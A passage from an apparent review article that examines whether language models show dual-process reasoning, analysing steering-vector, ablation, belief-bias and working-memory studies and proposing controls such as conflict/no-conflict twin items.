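This approximation avoids rerunning the model for every candidate. The best layers were in the middle of the network or somewhat later, such as layer 12 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

On 50 new problems, adding a habit's vector generally increased that habit, and subtracting the vector reduced it. Venhoff and colleagues also found that most of the vectors point in distinct directions. This counts against the simplest version of the fourth claim, in which a single direction represents all deliberate thinking. A vector for slow thinking might be a mixture of the vectors for these habits, weighted by how often each habit appears in long answers.

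Backtracking seems a good candidate for Type 2 processing because it involves setting aside a first response. But the experiment measured how much of the text showed backtracking, and a model can write "wait, let me try another way" without any reason to. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) also examined the answers. In 256 test problems per setting, steering changed the length of the reasoning and the amount of backtracking without consistently improving the answers. Stronger steering often changed more outcomes, both for better and for worse. *RealControlBench* (2026) lists more favourable results, including those of a method that cuts redundant reasoning and raises accuracy.

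Testing a model on the bat-and-ball problem and its no-conflict version would show whether a backtracking vector makes the model more careful or only less sure of itself. The model should abandon the answer of 10 cents in the original, where the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, but keep it in the no-conflict version, where the bat costs $1.00. If it abandons 10 cents equally often in both, the vector has made it less sure of its answers without making it better at detecting errors.

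### A valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion

Content effects offer a sharper test because logic and belief lead to different answers. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) includes this syllogism: all canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats. If both premises are true, any canine is both a cat and a dog, so at least one dog is a cat, assuming, as the researchers do, that canines exist. The argument is therefore valid, but its conclusion is false in the real world, which is possible because the first premise is also false.

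Many models still get such arguments wrong. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models and found that 12 did better when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap averaged 10.8 points but varied widely. Llama 3.2 3B scored 82 percent when the two agreed and 35 percent when they conflicted, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100 and 99 percent. The bias is therefore easiest to study in small open models, and it may no longer matter much in the strongest ones.

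Bertolazzi and colleagues built one vector from the difference between a model's activations on arguments it classified as valid and on those it classified as invalid. They built another from statements it classified as true and false. In the late layers where each vector could reliably flip the model's classification, the cosine between the two was roughly 0.5 to 0.6. The validity vector's cosines with two control vectors, one separating harmless from harmful requests and the other separating broader from narrower terms, were between −0.17 and 0.13.

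An example with invented numbers shows how such an overlap would mislead a model. Suppose the logic of the argument about cats puts the activations at +1 along the validity direction, and the model answers "valid" whenever this value is above 0. The absurd conclusion moves the activations 2 units against the plausibility direction. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.6, this lowers the validity value by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, to −0.2, and the model answers "invalid". If the cosine were 0.1, the value would fall only to 0.8 and the model would answer correctly.

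### Moving one judgment with the other's vector

As this account predicts, the vector for one judgment could change the other. In some late layers, the plausibility vector flipped a large share of the validity judgments, and the validity vector did the same to judgments of truth. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in the cosine between the two vectors corresponded to a content effect about 5.6 percentage points larger.

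The overlap may also come from the answer words. The vectors are taken from the last token, in late layers, where the model is about to write "valid" or "true". These words are close in meaning, while the answer words in the control tasks are less similar. An overlap that came only from the answer words should disappear if the model had to answer with arbitrary letters whose meanings were swapped from one prompt to the next.

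A chain of thought cut the content effect of Qwen2.5-32B from 34.8 to 9.6 points, but across the models it made no significant difference to the cosine between the two directions. So writing out steps seems to reduce the bias without separating the directions. Perhaps the model works out the logic in text and then bases its final judgment on that text. A default-interventionist would expect something like this, because on that view the automatic pull stays in place while deliberation overrides it. But a single process with better text to work from would give the same result.

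Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias without a chain of thought. They took the average activations on the validity task, subtracted those on the truth task, and added 1.5 times the difference. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 34.8 to 7.2 points, while accuracy hardly changed (81.6 to 82.2 percent).

These figures imply a cost. The content effect is the difference between average accuracy on no-conflict and conflict arguments, and the reported accuracy is the plain average of the two. From both numbers we can work out each part:

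| Qwen2.5-32B | Conflict arguments | No-conflict arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 64.2% | 99.0% |
| After steering | 78.6% | 85.8% |

With steering, the model improved on arguments where belief and logic conflict but lost nearly as much on those where they agree. A model that had learned to set belief aside should not do worse on the second kind. A combined score can hide this loss. The score used in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* is accuracy multiplied by 1 minus the bias. By that measure, this steering would count as a large success, raising the score from 0.53 to 0.76.

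By the same calculation, steering improved Qwen3-14B mainly on conflict arguments, as one would hope. Its accuracy rose from 75.9 to 94.6 percent on those arguments and from 97.2 to 98.9 percent on the rest. But the calculation relies on a reported accuracy of 96.70 percent after steering, which is exactly the figure reported for the same model with a chain of thought. It may be a copying error, so the result needs checking.

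### Fine-grained steering

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) used about 16,000 generated syllogisms in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. They subtracted the average activations for wrong judgments from the average activations for correct ones. Adding this difference with a positive strength α should therefore push a model towards correct answers. The table shows some of their results at the best α for each model.

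| Model | Accuracy (%) | Content effect (points) | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2 → 73.6 | 44.0 → 6.4 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 → 85.1 | 30.8 → 14.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0 → 83.3 | 8.5 → 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9 → 89.9 | 5.4 → 1.0 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8, no gain | 17.5, no gain | 0 |

For two of these models the best strength was negative, which means steering away from the activations that led to correct answers. Valentino and colleagues found that a negative α generally raised accuracy on valid arguments and a positive α raised it on invalid ones, which may help explain this. So the vector seems mostly to shift the threshold for answering "valid", and the best direction depends on whether the model says "valid" too rarely or too often.

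Their measure of the content effect can't distinguish such a shift from better reasoning. It averages two differences in accuracy, one of which is between valid and invalid arguments of equal plausibility. A model that answered "valid" 80 percent of the time, whatever the argument, would get 80 percent of valid arguments right and 20 percent of invalid ones. Its measured content effect would be 30 points, the average of 60 and 0, even though content had no effect on its answers.

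The fine-grained method, K-CAST, sets the sign of α separately for each argument. It finds the training examples whose activations are nearest to the argument's, then steers towards "valid" if most of them are valid arguments and towards "invalid" otherwise. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B, which the fixed vector couldn't improve, rose from 77.8 to 92.6 percent, and its content effect fell from 17.5 to 4.0 points. Qwen 2.5 3B gained no accuracy, though its content effect fell slightly.

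K-CAST in effect works out the answer with a classifier and then steers the model to output it. The improvement in Llama still shows that the activations held information about validity that the model's answers didn't reflect. Psychologists might compare this to a person who has a correct intuition but gives the believable answer because the intuition is too weak to override it. However, the information may be shallow. If the nearest training examples share the argument's logical form, the classifier only has to recognise that form.

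The vectors had some side effects. By the standard measure, Gemma 2 9B became 8.6 percent worse at predicting ordinary English text, and its accuracy on a different test of deduction dropped from 62 to 52 percent. Llama 3.2 1B improved on that test from 50 to 54 percent. If the vectors had produced a general ability to ignore content, their effects on that test should have been more similar across the two models.

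### Testing whether a vector is Type 2

A steering vector can make a model's reasoning longer without representing Type 2 thinking. It may instead make the style wordier, delay the end of the answer, or lower the model's confidence so that it keeps checking. Lower confidence would even produce some real corrections.

The first control is a set of random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), which steers models towards using analogies, found an effect specific to its analogy vector. That vector raised the overall quality score to 3.94, while random vectors left it at about 3.22. Random vectors can be too easy to beat, though, because they mostly point in directions that the model's activations rarely take. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) adds a stricter control, a vector built in the usual way but with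 shuffled labels. Its real vector beat both controls. But in the small steering experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, a quarter of the random directions did as well as the targeted one.

Reversing the sign of a steering vector is another easy check. *Slot Machines* (2026) asked a model whether there was a conflict in what it had read. One of the paper's vectors made "yes" more likely both when added and when subtracted, which suggests that both versions just damaged the model.

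Steering experiments also need to control for answer length. Researchers can sample many unsteered answers to each question and pick the ones that are as long as the steered answer. If these are equally accurate, the vector adds nothing to accuracy beyond the effect of length. Lin and colleagues' comparison with "Wait" partly controls for this, but it adds the extra tokens only after the model has finished. Long answers that the model writes without such prompting are a stronger baseline.

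The most informative comparison is between conflict items and their no-conflict twins. Invented accuracies show how the explanations differ:

| What the vector does | Conflict items | No-conflict twins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no steering) | 60% | 95% |
| Only lengthens the answer | 60% | 95% |
| Makes the model doubt its first answer | 75% | 80% |
| Helps it set aside a wrong first answer | 80% | 95% |

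The results for the steered Qwen2.5-32B resemble the third row. To count as Type 2, a vector would have to produce the pattern in the fourth row, and the gain should come from fewer lure responses, not from fewer errors of every kind. The test should also include hard items without a lure, because a vector that improves reasoning in general would help just as much on those.

The thinking-speed vector has not been tested this way, since Lin and colleagues evaluated it on benchmarks without such twins. Their four models are open, and a few hundred pairs in the style of the bat-and-ball problem would be enough for the test. The models may already solve nearly all such problems at normal speed, so the fast setting is probably the useful one to test. If α = 16 makes the models answer "10 cents" on the original problems but doesn't affect their answers to the twins, the vector controls something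 that normally suppresses the lure. If it increases wrong answers of every kind, hurried reasoning is enough to explain the result.

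## Removing one process and sparing the other

To show that a model's fast and slow answers come from different parts of it, researchers have to disable what one kind of answer depends on and find that the other kind survives, then do the reverse. A steering vector that makes the model think for longer doesn't show this. In the most complete attempt at this test, *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim, Pavlick and Frank compare people, small transformers and large language models on the same kind of problem.

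### Comparing ranks and chaining premises

You have probably never compared a windmill with a toaster, but you know at once that the windmill is larger because you know roughly how large each one is. If you read that Max is shorter than Leo, Zoe is shorter than Owen, and Owen is shorter than Max, you have to link the three statements to find out whether Leo is taller than Zoe. Both comparisons are examples of *transitive inference*, which uses known relations (A is above B, and B is above C) to derive a new one (A is above C).

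Russin and colleagues call the first strategy geometric because a learner who has stored a rank for every item can compare any two of them, like points on a line. They call the second algebraic because it applies one rule step by step to whatever items the premises mention.

*Symbolic distance*, the number of premises between two items, should affect the two strategies in opposite ways. In the order Leo, Max, Owen, Zoe, the distance from Leo to Max is 1 and from Leo to Zoe is 3. Someone who remembers the ranks imprecisely could easily confuse Leo with Max but would rarely confuse Leo with Zoe. Someone who chains the premises needs only one to compare Leo with Max but three to compare Leo with Zoe, so they have more chances to make a mistake or run out of time on the second pair.

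The researchers turned this into two formulas. If a person compares ranks that differ by d, and the comparison has random noise with standard deviation σ, then

P(correct) = Φ(d / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For chaining, they assume that the person starts at one item and moves along the order in a random direction until they reach either the other item or the end. If this takes L steps and the person has time for K, they answer correctly when L ≤ K and guess otherwise:

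P(correct) = ½ + ½ P(L ≤ K)

The table gives the results for an order of nine items, using the researchers' illustrative settings (σ = 3, and K equally likely to be any number from 1 to 5). Questions never involve the first or last item, and comparing neighbours requires no chaining.

| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing ranks (% correct) | 63.1 | 74.8 | 84.1 | 90.9 | 95.2 | 97.7 |
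| Chaining premises (% correct) | 100 | 85 | 82.5 | 80 | 77.5 | 75 |

Changing the settings changes the exact percentages, but the two trends stay opposite. Psychologists have known the rising trend for decades as the symbolic distance effect and have found it in pigeons, rats and monkeys as well as people.

### Opposite distance effects in people and models

In the first experiment, 40 people learned the order in which some aliens preferred seven objects. They answered 100 questions with feedback, all about objects next to each other in that order. In one test, people then answered questions about the same seven objects from memory, with the clues hidden. Another test used new objects and displayed all the clues.

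Each additional step of distance raised the odds of a correct answer by about 33 percent on the familiar objects and lowered them by about 32 percent on the new ones. Response times on the new objects rose from about 5 seconds for neighbours to about 15 seconds for the most distant pair, while those on the familiar objects stayed between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds.

Only 22 of the 40 participants showed both accuracy trends individually. Each person answered only 40 questions per test, so individual trends are noisy, and the other 18 may have reasoned the same way. Response times were more consistent, and 39 of the 40 participants took longer on more distant pairs of new objects.

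Difficulty alone can't explain these results, because greater distance made one test easier and the other harder. But the tests also gave people different information. They had only learned ranks to compare in the familiar test and only clues to chain together for the new objects. People could have worked out ranks from the clues before answering, which would have produced the usual distance effect, but apparently they didn't. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people use two procedures, though the same machinery might carry out both.

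Ten small four-layer transformers showed the same two trends, which is less surprising because the researchers had trained them to write out a chain of premises. The researchers also trained other networks to write the relation inferred so far at each step, instead of copying the next premise. These networks needed slightly fewer steps for distant pairs than for close ones, so a model could reason step by step without showing the reverse distance effect.

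Russin and colleagues tested 22 open large language models that had between 1 and 70 billion parameters and no special training for the task. To test stored knowledge, they asked the models to compare familiar items on five dimensions, such as the populations of countries and the weights of animals. To test reasoning from the prompt, they gave the models ten statements, in scrambled order, about the heights of 11 people. Of the 18 models that did better than chance on the familiar items, 15 showed the predicted reversal, in which accuracy rose with the distance between two items in a familiar order but fell with distance in a new one. The researchers suggest that the fall may reflect the limited number of steps that fit into one forward pass. When the models wrote a chain of thought, 18 of 19 used more tokens for the new orders than for the familiar ones, and more for distant pairs than for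 close ones.

### Premises that contradict prior knowledge

The two strategies can also compete. In a second experiment, people read eight statements that put nine animals in order of weight, then said which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. The statements were true for 49 people and shuffled for the other 50, who might have read that a dog is heavier than a horse. Accuracy rose with distance when the statements were true and fell with distance when they were shuffled. People made the most errors when the statements contradicted the real order.

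More people in the shuffled group dropped out or scored at chance, and the researchers excluded them from the main analysis. This could have made the two groups differ in ability, but the effects remained significant when the researchers included those who scored at chance.

The 22 language models received premises that were true, reversed or shuffled, along with an instruction to ignore outside knowledge. Each model was tested on five dimensions, and accuracy was higher with true premises than with reversed ones in 81 of the 110 combinations of model and dimension. Models that knew the real order better tended to do worse when the premises reversed that order.

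The models' knowledge influenced their answers despite an instruction in the prompt not to use it. This interference is some evidence of autonomy, the defining feature of Type 1 processing.

In 98 of the 110 combinations, accuracy on reversed premises rose as the researchers allowed a longer chain of thought, up to 1,024 tokens. More distant pairs needed more tokens. But a chain of thought also helped with the heights of people the models knew nothing about, where there was no prior knowledge to overcome, so some of the improvement on reversed premises may come from better chaining in general.

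### When a network learns both strategies

Comparing ranks is only worthwhile for an order that comes up often. Suppose learning an order takes 160 units of work, each comparison or chaining step takes 1, and chaining takes three steps per question on average. For 500 questions about a single order, comparing ranks takes 160 + 500 = 660 units and chaining takes 1,500. If the same number of questions cover 100 different orders, comparing ranks takes 100 × 160 + 500 = 16,500 units, while chaining still takes 1,500.

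Russin and colleagues tested this idea by training small transformers on 100 orders of the same items and varying how often each order appeared. When a few orders dominated, the networks became good at answering from memory and poor at new orders. When all orders were about equally common, the reverse happened. A wide range of training mixtures in between produced networks good at both.

Networks that saw the same order in every training example never learned to overcome that order when the premises contradicted it, even when nearly all the examples included written reasoning. Ordinary text contains many stable facts as well as many names and quantities that change from one passage to the next, which may be part of the reason large language models have both abilities. But nobody has varied the training data of a large model to check.

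### Erasing the ranks and ablating the heads

To disable the comparison of ranks, the researchers looked for a *rank direction*, the direction in activation space along which items' activations vary with their rank. They collected the residual stream h wherever a familiar item appeared, then calculated the average vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers in h vary together. The edit is

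a = uᵀ Σ^(−½) (h − μ)

h ← h − a Σ^(½) u

Here u is the rank direction, a vector of length 1 in a space rescaled by Σ^(−½) to remove correlations between the numbers, and a is the item's coordinate along u. The edit sets this coordinate to the average, so Spain and Germany no longer differ along the direction that encoded their populations. On the data used to find u, a linear probe could then do no better than guess the average rank. The researchers made this edit in every layer and at every mention of an item, including those in the chain of thought.

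To disable chaining, they scored each attention head by how much it attended, while the model was reasoning, to the premises about the items under discussion. They then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with their averages. They did this to 2 of 32 heads in each small network and 32 of 4,096 in Qwen3-32B, the one large model they intervened on.

| Intervention | Familiar items, answered directly | Items in the prompt, answered after reasoning |
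|---|---|---|
| Erase the rank direction | Impaired | Largely spared |
| Ablate the heads that read the premises | Largely spared | Impaired |

This double dissociation appeared in both the small networks and Qwen3-32B. Erasing the ranks also removed the small networks' bias towards the familiar order when the premises reversed that order.

For comparison, the researchers erased random directions and ablated the same number of random heads. In the small networks they averaged over 20 random sets of heads. The control was weaker in Qwen3-32B, where they tried only one set because each required generating every chain of thought again. With 90 questions per condition in Qwen3-32B, the standard error of each accuracy score could be as large as 5 percentage points, so accuracy that looks unchanged could have fallen by several points. Ablating 16 heads impaired reasoning about the populations of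 US states but was not enough to impair it for countries or cities.

A double dissociation can also arise if a single variable controls how much weight a model gives to stored answers, but further experiments on the small networks make this explanation unlikely. When the researchers reversed the rank direction, direct answers fell below chance. When they wrote a random new order into it, direct answers increasingly followed that order, but answers after eight steps of reasoning did not. Changing a single variable could make a network rely less on its stored ranks, but it couldn't give the network a particular new order. The rank direction therefore seems to hold the ranks themselves.

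### Reading the premises or reasoning about them

The researchers chose heads that read the premises during reasoning. A model that can't read the premises can't chain them, and the familiar questions given to Qwen3-32B had no premises. So this half of the double dissociation is close to what one would expect from how they chose the heads. The other half is more informative, because a model could well have used stored ranks while reasoning about familiar countries, but erasing those ranks left the reasoning largely intact.

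The reported accuracies combine distances 2 to 6 and leave out neighbours, which are at distance 1. Questions about neighbours would help to show what the heads do, because a single premise answers them and the model only has to find it, without chaining premises together. If ablating the heads lowered accuracy as much for neighbours as for distant pairs, the heads would mainly look up premises. If it lowered accuracy only for distant pairs, the heads would be more specific to chaining.

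The experiment also confounds where the information comes from with how the model answers. The researchers tested stored knowledge with direct answers, and information in the prompt with answers after a chain of thought, so their result fits two of the five claims, that Type 1 is a single forward pass and that Type 1 is answering from the weights. To separate these claims, they could erase the ranks and then ask Qwen3-32B to reason about familiar populations in a chain of thought. If its answers were still impaired, the source of the information would matter more than whether the model wrote a chain of thought.

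Russin and colleagues connect the geometric and algebraic strategies to an earlier dual process theory of transitive inference, although the strategies are not defined by autonomy or working memory. In that theory, an intuitive route depends on long-term memory and an analytic route on working memory. The interference from reversed premises fits the theory's account of the intuitive route. Its account of the analytic route still has to be tested with the working-memory test described earlier, which should impair chaining more than the comparison of ranks.

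The result also concerns only one task. Ranks are unusually easy to erase because a single direction can represent them. There may be no such direction for the pull towards "10 cents" on the bat-and-ball problem, and solving that problem takes algebra instead of a search through premises.

### Brain lesions and midazolam

Russin and colleagues compare their interventions with brain damage. In a 1997 study, rodents with lesions affecting the hippocampus, a region important for memory, had trouble making inferences from relations they had learned, which resembles the effect of erasing the ranks. In a 1999 study, patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex could not put names in order when the premises were scrambled, which resembles the effect of ablating the heads. But the two studies tested different species on different tasks, so together they are weaker evidence of a double dissociation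 than two interventions on one model.

A third comparison uses midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs explicit memory but not implicit memory. In a 2006 experiment by Frank and colleagues, people who took it before learning an order did better on new pairs afterwards (p = 0.03, with 11 people in each group). The proposed explanation is that reasoning over explicit memories interferes with implicit learning. This is hard to reconcile with the lesion study, where lesions affecting the hippocampus made inference worse, because explicit memory depends heavily on the hippocampus.

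The researchers imitated the drug by ablating the context-reading heads while small networks learned a fixed order. The networks became better at comparing familiar items that were not neighbours and worse at new orders. Ablating random heads produced part of this effect. Targeted ablation did better than random ablation in 8 of 10 networks on pairs that included the first or last item, and in 7 of 10 on the other pairs.

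In these networks, ablating random heads also damaged reasoning about new orders roughly as much as ablating the context-reading heads did. Reasoning was apparently spread over more heads than in the networks used for the main double dissociation, although both sets had the same architecture. So networks can differ in how cleanly their abilities separate, which is a reason to repeat the Qwen3-32B experiment on other large models.

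### Answers from memory and answers from the prompt

Earlier studies looked for separate mechanisms using questions where stored knowledge conflicts with the prompt. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital. A model could answer "Warsaw" from memory or "London" from the prompt. Yu and colleagues applied the output step of the logit lens to individual attention heads and found that some favoured "Warsaw" and others "London".

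When Yu and colleagues multiplied the value vectors of one memory head in Pythia-1.4b by a negative number, which reversed the head's contribution, the model gave the city from the prompt 88 percent of the time and the memorised one 4 percent. Pushing the model towards memorised answers was harder. Models relied more on memory when the country they were asked about appeared often in their training data.

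"Warsaw" and "London" are competing answers to the same question, so anything that makes one more likely will usually make the other less likely. The experiment therefore measures a single balance between them and does not show a double dissociation. To find out whether the abilities are separable, researchers need one task that requires only memory and another that requires only the prompt.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, used two tasks of this kind, *retrieval* (locating information in the prompt) and *recall* (using stored knowledge). They trained a classifier on the outputs of attention heads to find the heads that mattered most for each task. They then silenced each group of heads and measured the percentage of answers that stayed close to the originals. The first row shows the result of silencing an equal number of random heads.

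| Heads silenced | Qwen3-8B: retrieval | Qwen3-8B: recall | Llama 3.1 8B: retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75 | 54 | 85 | 84 |
| Retrieval heads | 38 | 58 | 8 | 33 |
| Recall heads | 71 | 30 | 75 | 38 |

Qwen3-8B shows a double dissociation, but in Llama 3.1 8B, silencing the retrieval heads damaged recall about as much as silencing the recall heads did. Across the three points for Llama, a higher retrieval score also always goes with a higher recall score, so one hidden quantity could explain all three.

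On a graded measure of text similarity, however, Llama also shows a double dissociation. Without its retrieval heads, it scores 45 for retrieval and 72 for recall. Without its recall heads, it scores 87 for retrieval and 57 for recall. So whether explaining Llama's results takes one quantity or two depends on the measure. Even the clear result for Qwen doesn't separate Type 1 from Type 2, because copying a fact from the prompt can be as effortless as remembering one.

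*Reason to Rote* (2025) reports a single dissociation, in which ablating two important attention heads sharply reduced a model's ability to reason but did less damage to answers it had memorised. The paper's explanation is that the model spreads its memories over many tokens, so enough information survives the ablation. But the memorised answers might also just be easier to produce. The study also found that memorisation relied on the same mechanisms the model used to generalise, which doesn't fit well with two independent systems.

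The cleanest separation comes from hybrid models, which are built with two kinds of memory. Attention keeps a record for each earlier token, while a recurrent state holds a running summary that the model updates as it reads. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on two such models, using two prompts that contained different facts and asked for answers in different languages. The researchers gave each model the attention memory from one prompt and the recurrent state from the other. On at least 99 percent of items in both models, the answer contained the fact from the first prompt in the language requested by the second.

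Replacing either memory changes one property of the answer and leaves the other unchanged, so this is a double dissociation. But choosing a language is no more deliberate than looking up a fact, and both pieces of information came from the prompt. The experiment is therefore an example of two separable mechanisms that don't correspond to fast and slow thinking.

### Following a new definition

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, the Stroop-style study of redefined words, measures how strongly a word's usual meaning interferes with its new one. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor", so the model should prefer "forest" to "hospital". The control prompt gives the same definition to a word with few associations, such as "class".

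All 11 models and versions tested showed interference from the usual meaning. On average, this interference reduced the odds of the newly defined answer over the familiar one by a factor of between about 4 and 15. Accuracy alone would often miss this, because a model can still favor the newly defined answer. In the "doctor" example, one small Gemma model preferred "forest" by about 3,000 to 1, but when neutral words replaced "doctor", the ratio averaged about 17 million to 1. For most kinds of definition, the interference was greater when the model already had a stronger preference for the familiar answer.

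The study then tried to remove the interference in five small models, using definitions that reverse a word's meaning. For instance, a prompt might define "small" as "big", while the familiar answer would be "tiny". Copying activations from the control prompt at three positions (the word being defined, its new meaning and the word in the question) restored 92 to 106 percent of the lost preference for the new answer.

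When the activation at the new meaning came from a different item, recovery fell in all 142 cases. The score for the familiar answer still dropped, but the score for the correct answer dropped much further. To say "big", a model therefore has to keep "big" available as well as weaken "tiny", much as a person has to hold an alternative in mind while setting aside an automatic response.

This is a single dissociation at most, because the swapped activation mainly affected the correct answer and no intervention did the reverse. A simpler explanation may be that the swapped activation pointed the model to the wrong word, since the other item usually had a different new meaning, such as "cold". Swapping activations between items with the same new meaning would test this.

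### Conflict adaptation and its ablation

Dual process theorists expect a reasoner to detect when a habit must be overridden, as well as to override it. Hu's Stroop study comes closest to testing this detection with an ablation. In that study, 12 of 13 models did better on a conflict item when it followed another conflict item.

Each picture contained two colour words, and the model had to name the ink colour of both. The words had no colours in common, so the model couldn't improve by repeating an answer. Only one of the 13 models didn't improve, and it named every colour correctly, so it had little room to do better.

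Hu used a tool that breaks activations into many simpler features to find those in InternVL 3.5 4B that were active together and responded to conflict. He set a group of them in layers 24 and 25 to zero. The table shows how often the model then got the second word wrong when its meaning and ink colour conflicted.

| First word | Errors before ablation | Errors after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 17.5% | 59.2% |
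| Conflict | 2.5% | 20.8% |

Errors on second words without a conflict hardly changed. This is a single dissociation, since no other ablation impaired the no-conflict items and spared the conflict items. The conflict items were also harder to begin with, so general damage could affect them more. The ablated model sometimes repeated the word "ink" instead of naming a colour, which is some evidence of general damage. The features were also active in many unrelated contexts. Ablating other equally active features would show how much of the effect is specific to this group.

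The ablation also didn't remove conflict adaptation. Afterwards, the model still made far fewer errors when the first word had been a conflict item (20.8 against 59.2 percent). The features therefore help the model name the right colour, but the benefit of a previous conflict must come at least partly from somewhere else.

Hu suggests that a conflict may help the model understand the task. If the first word is "RED" in red ink, the answer "red" fits both reading the word and naming the ink. If the ink is blue, the answer "blue" fits only naming the ink. The model has this answer in its context when it reaches the second word, so it could do better by continuing the pattern, without any monitor that detects conflict. Adding a solved conflict item to the instructions would make the task equally clear in both conditions. If the advantage of a previous conflict then disappeared, conflict adaptation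 in these models would result from clearer instructions.

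## Working memory, self-monitoring and the decision to deliberate

Type 2 processing requires working memory by definition, so a language model with Type 2 processing should have something that functions as working memory. Many dual process theories also include a monitor that determines when to deliberate. For example, a person notices that 10 cents feels wrong as an answer to the bat-and-ball problem, or that another answer is competing with it, and starts to work the problem out. A model with Type 2 processing might lack such a monitor, because it could write a chain of thought on every problem without detecting a need for one.

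A monitor of this kind would be a loop with four links, and researchers can test each link separately.

| Link | On the bat-and-ball problem | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The activations register that 10 cents and 5 cents are competing | Compare conflict items with their twins and with hard items that have no lure |
| Reading | The model can use the signal, for instance to report it | Change the signal, keep the text the same, and see whether the report changes |
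| Effect | The signal changes later processing | Remove the signal and see what else changes |
| Deliberation | The change is more or better reasoning | Measure the length of the chain of thought and how often it corrects the lure |

A model can have a self-monitoring signal without using it to decide whether to deliberate, just as a thermometer can show that a room is cold without turning on the heating.

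### Memory gates in a small transformer

*Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong et al., 2026) found that a diverse set of pretrained models had limited working memory, even though attention gives each position in a transformer access to everything before it. A two-layer transformer trained on the same kind of task could solve it perfectly, so the limits don't follow from the architecture alone.

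Working memory also has to be selective, and some neuroscientists describe this selection in terms of gates. An input gate controls whether an item enters memory and where it goes, and an output gate controls which stored item a person uses next. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with two layers and two attention heads per layer on a memory task designed for people, then looked for such gates in them.

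At each step of the task, the model receives an instruction (Store or Ignore), the name of a register and a symbol. It has to output "same" if the symbol matches the one in that register and "different" if it doesn't. If the instruction is Store, the new symbol then replaces the old one. Suppose register A holds a 5 and the model receives "Ignore, A, 3". The correct response is "different", and the register still holds the 5. If the next step is "Store, A, 5", the correct response is "same".

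After training, the key at each symbol's position combined the instruction, the register and the symbol, and symbols marked Ignore received almost no attention. The keys therefore worked as an input gate. Replacing a key with one from a sequence that had Ignore in place of Store confirmed this, because the model then answered as if it had never stored the symbol. The queries worked as an output gate by selecting the register specified in the current step.

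The gates developed only when the task required them. In a control version where each register had its own set of symbols, a model could succeed without keeping track of registers, and the same mechanism did not emerge. Models also had more trouble when they had more items to manage, even though every earlier symbol was still in the input.

These tiny models learned only one task, so they show what attention can learn to do but don't establish what a large model does. Opening and closing a gate also isn't deliberation. But the results suggest that a system that can look up everything it has read might still have a limited working memory because managing the items is difficult. This matters for the earlier working-memory test, in which a model keeps track of unrelated material while solving a problem, because the test only makes sense if that material uses up a limited resource.

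### A workspace of words

The best evidence for something like working memory in a large model comes from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The paper starts from global workspace theory, which says that many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel outside awareness, and that a few of their results enter a shared workspace where other processes can use them. In the paper's example, a reader's brain adjusts their posture and breathing without their noticing, while a plan to go shopping is something they can describe and control.

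Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of Claude's activations that the model can put into words. They used a variant of the logit lens called the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer l, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream would affect the final layer at the same position and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix Jₗ, and the lens is

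p = softmax(norm(Jₗhₗ) · W)

This is the logit lens with Jₗ included. It lists the words that the vector hₗ tends to make the model say, now or later, so a word can rank high even if the model is about to write something else.

No more than about 25 of these word vectors were strongly active at once, and they accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues treat this small part as the model's workspace, which occupies the middle layers. The lens shows mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model and the next token in the last few layers.

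In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the soccer vector with the rugby vector, the model answered "rugby". To test whether the workspace has a special role in such reports, they split the model's usual representation of each concept into a part inside the workspace, which accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the representation's variance, and a part outside it. They then gave both parts the same strength. Swapping the inside part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the outside part.

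This contrast comes partly from the method, because the lens selects vectors for their effect on the model's words. Other experiments are more informative because the model never has to mention the concept. In one, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while it copied a sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, so the model had done the calculation without writing any of it down.

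The most relevant experiment for dual process theory used one passage and two questions. The passage stopped where the next word should be an adjective. When the question was what the next word would be, the model used its knowledge of grammar to give an adjective, "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" never appeared in the workspace. When the question was which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the workspace at three positions in the passage.

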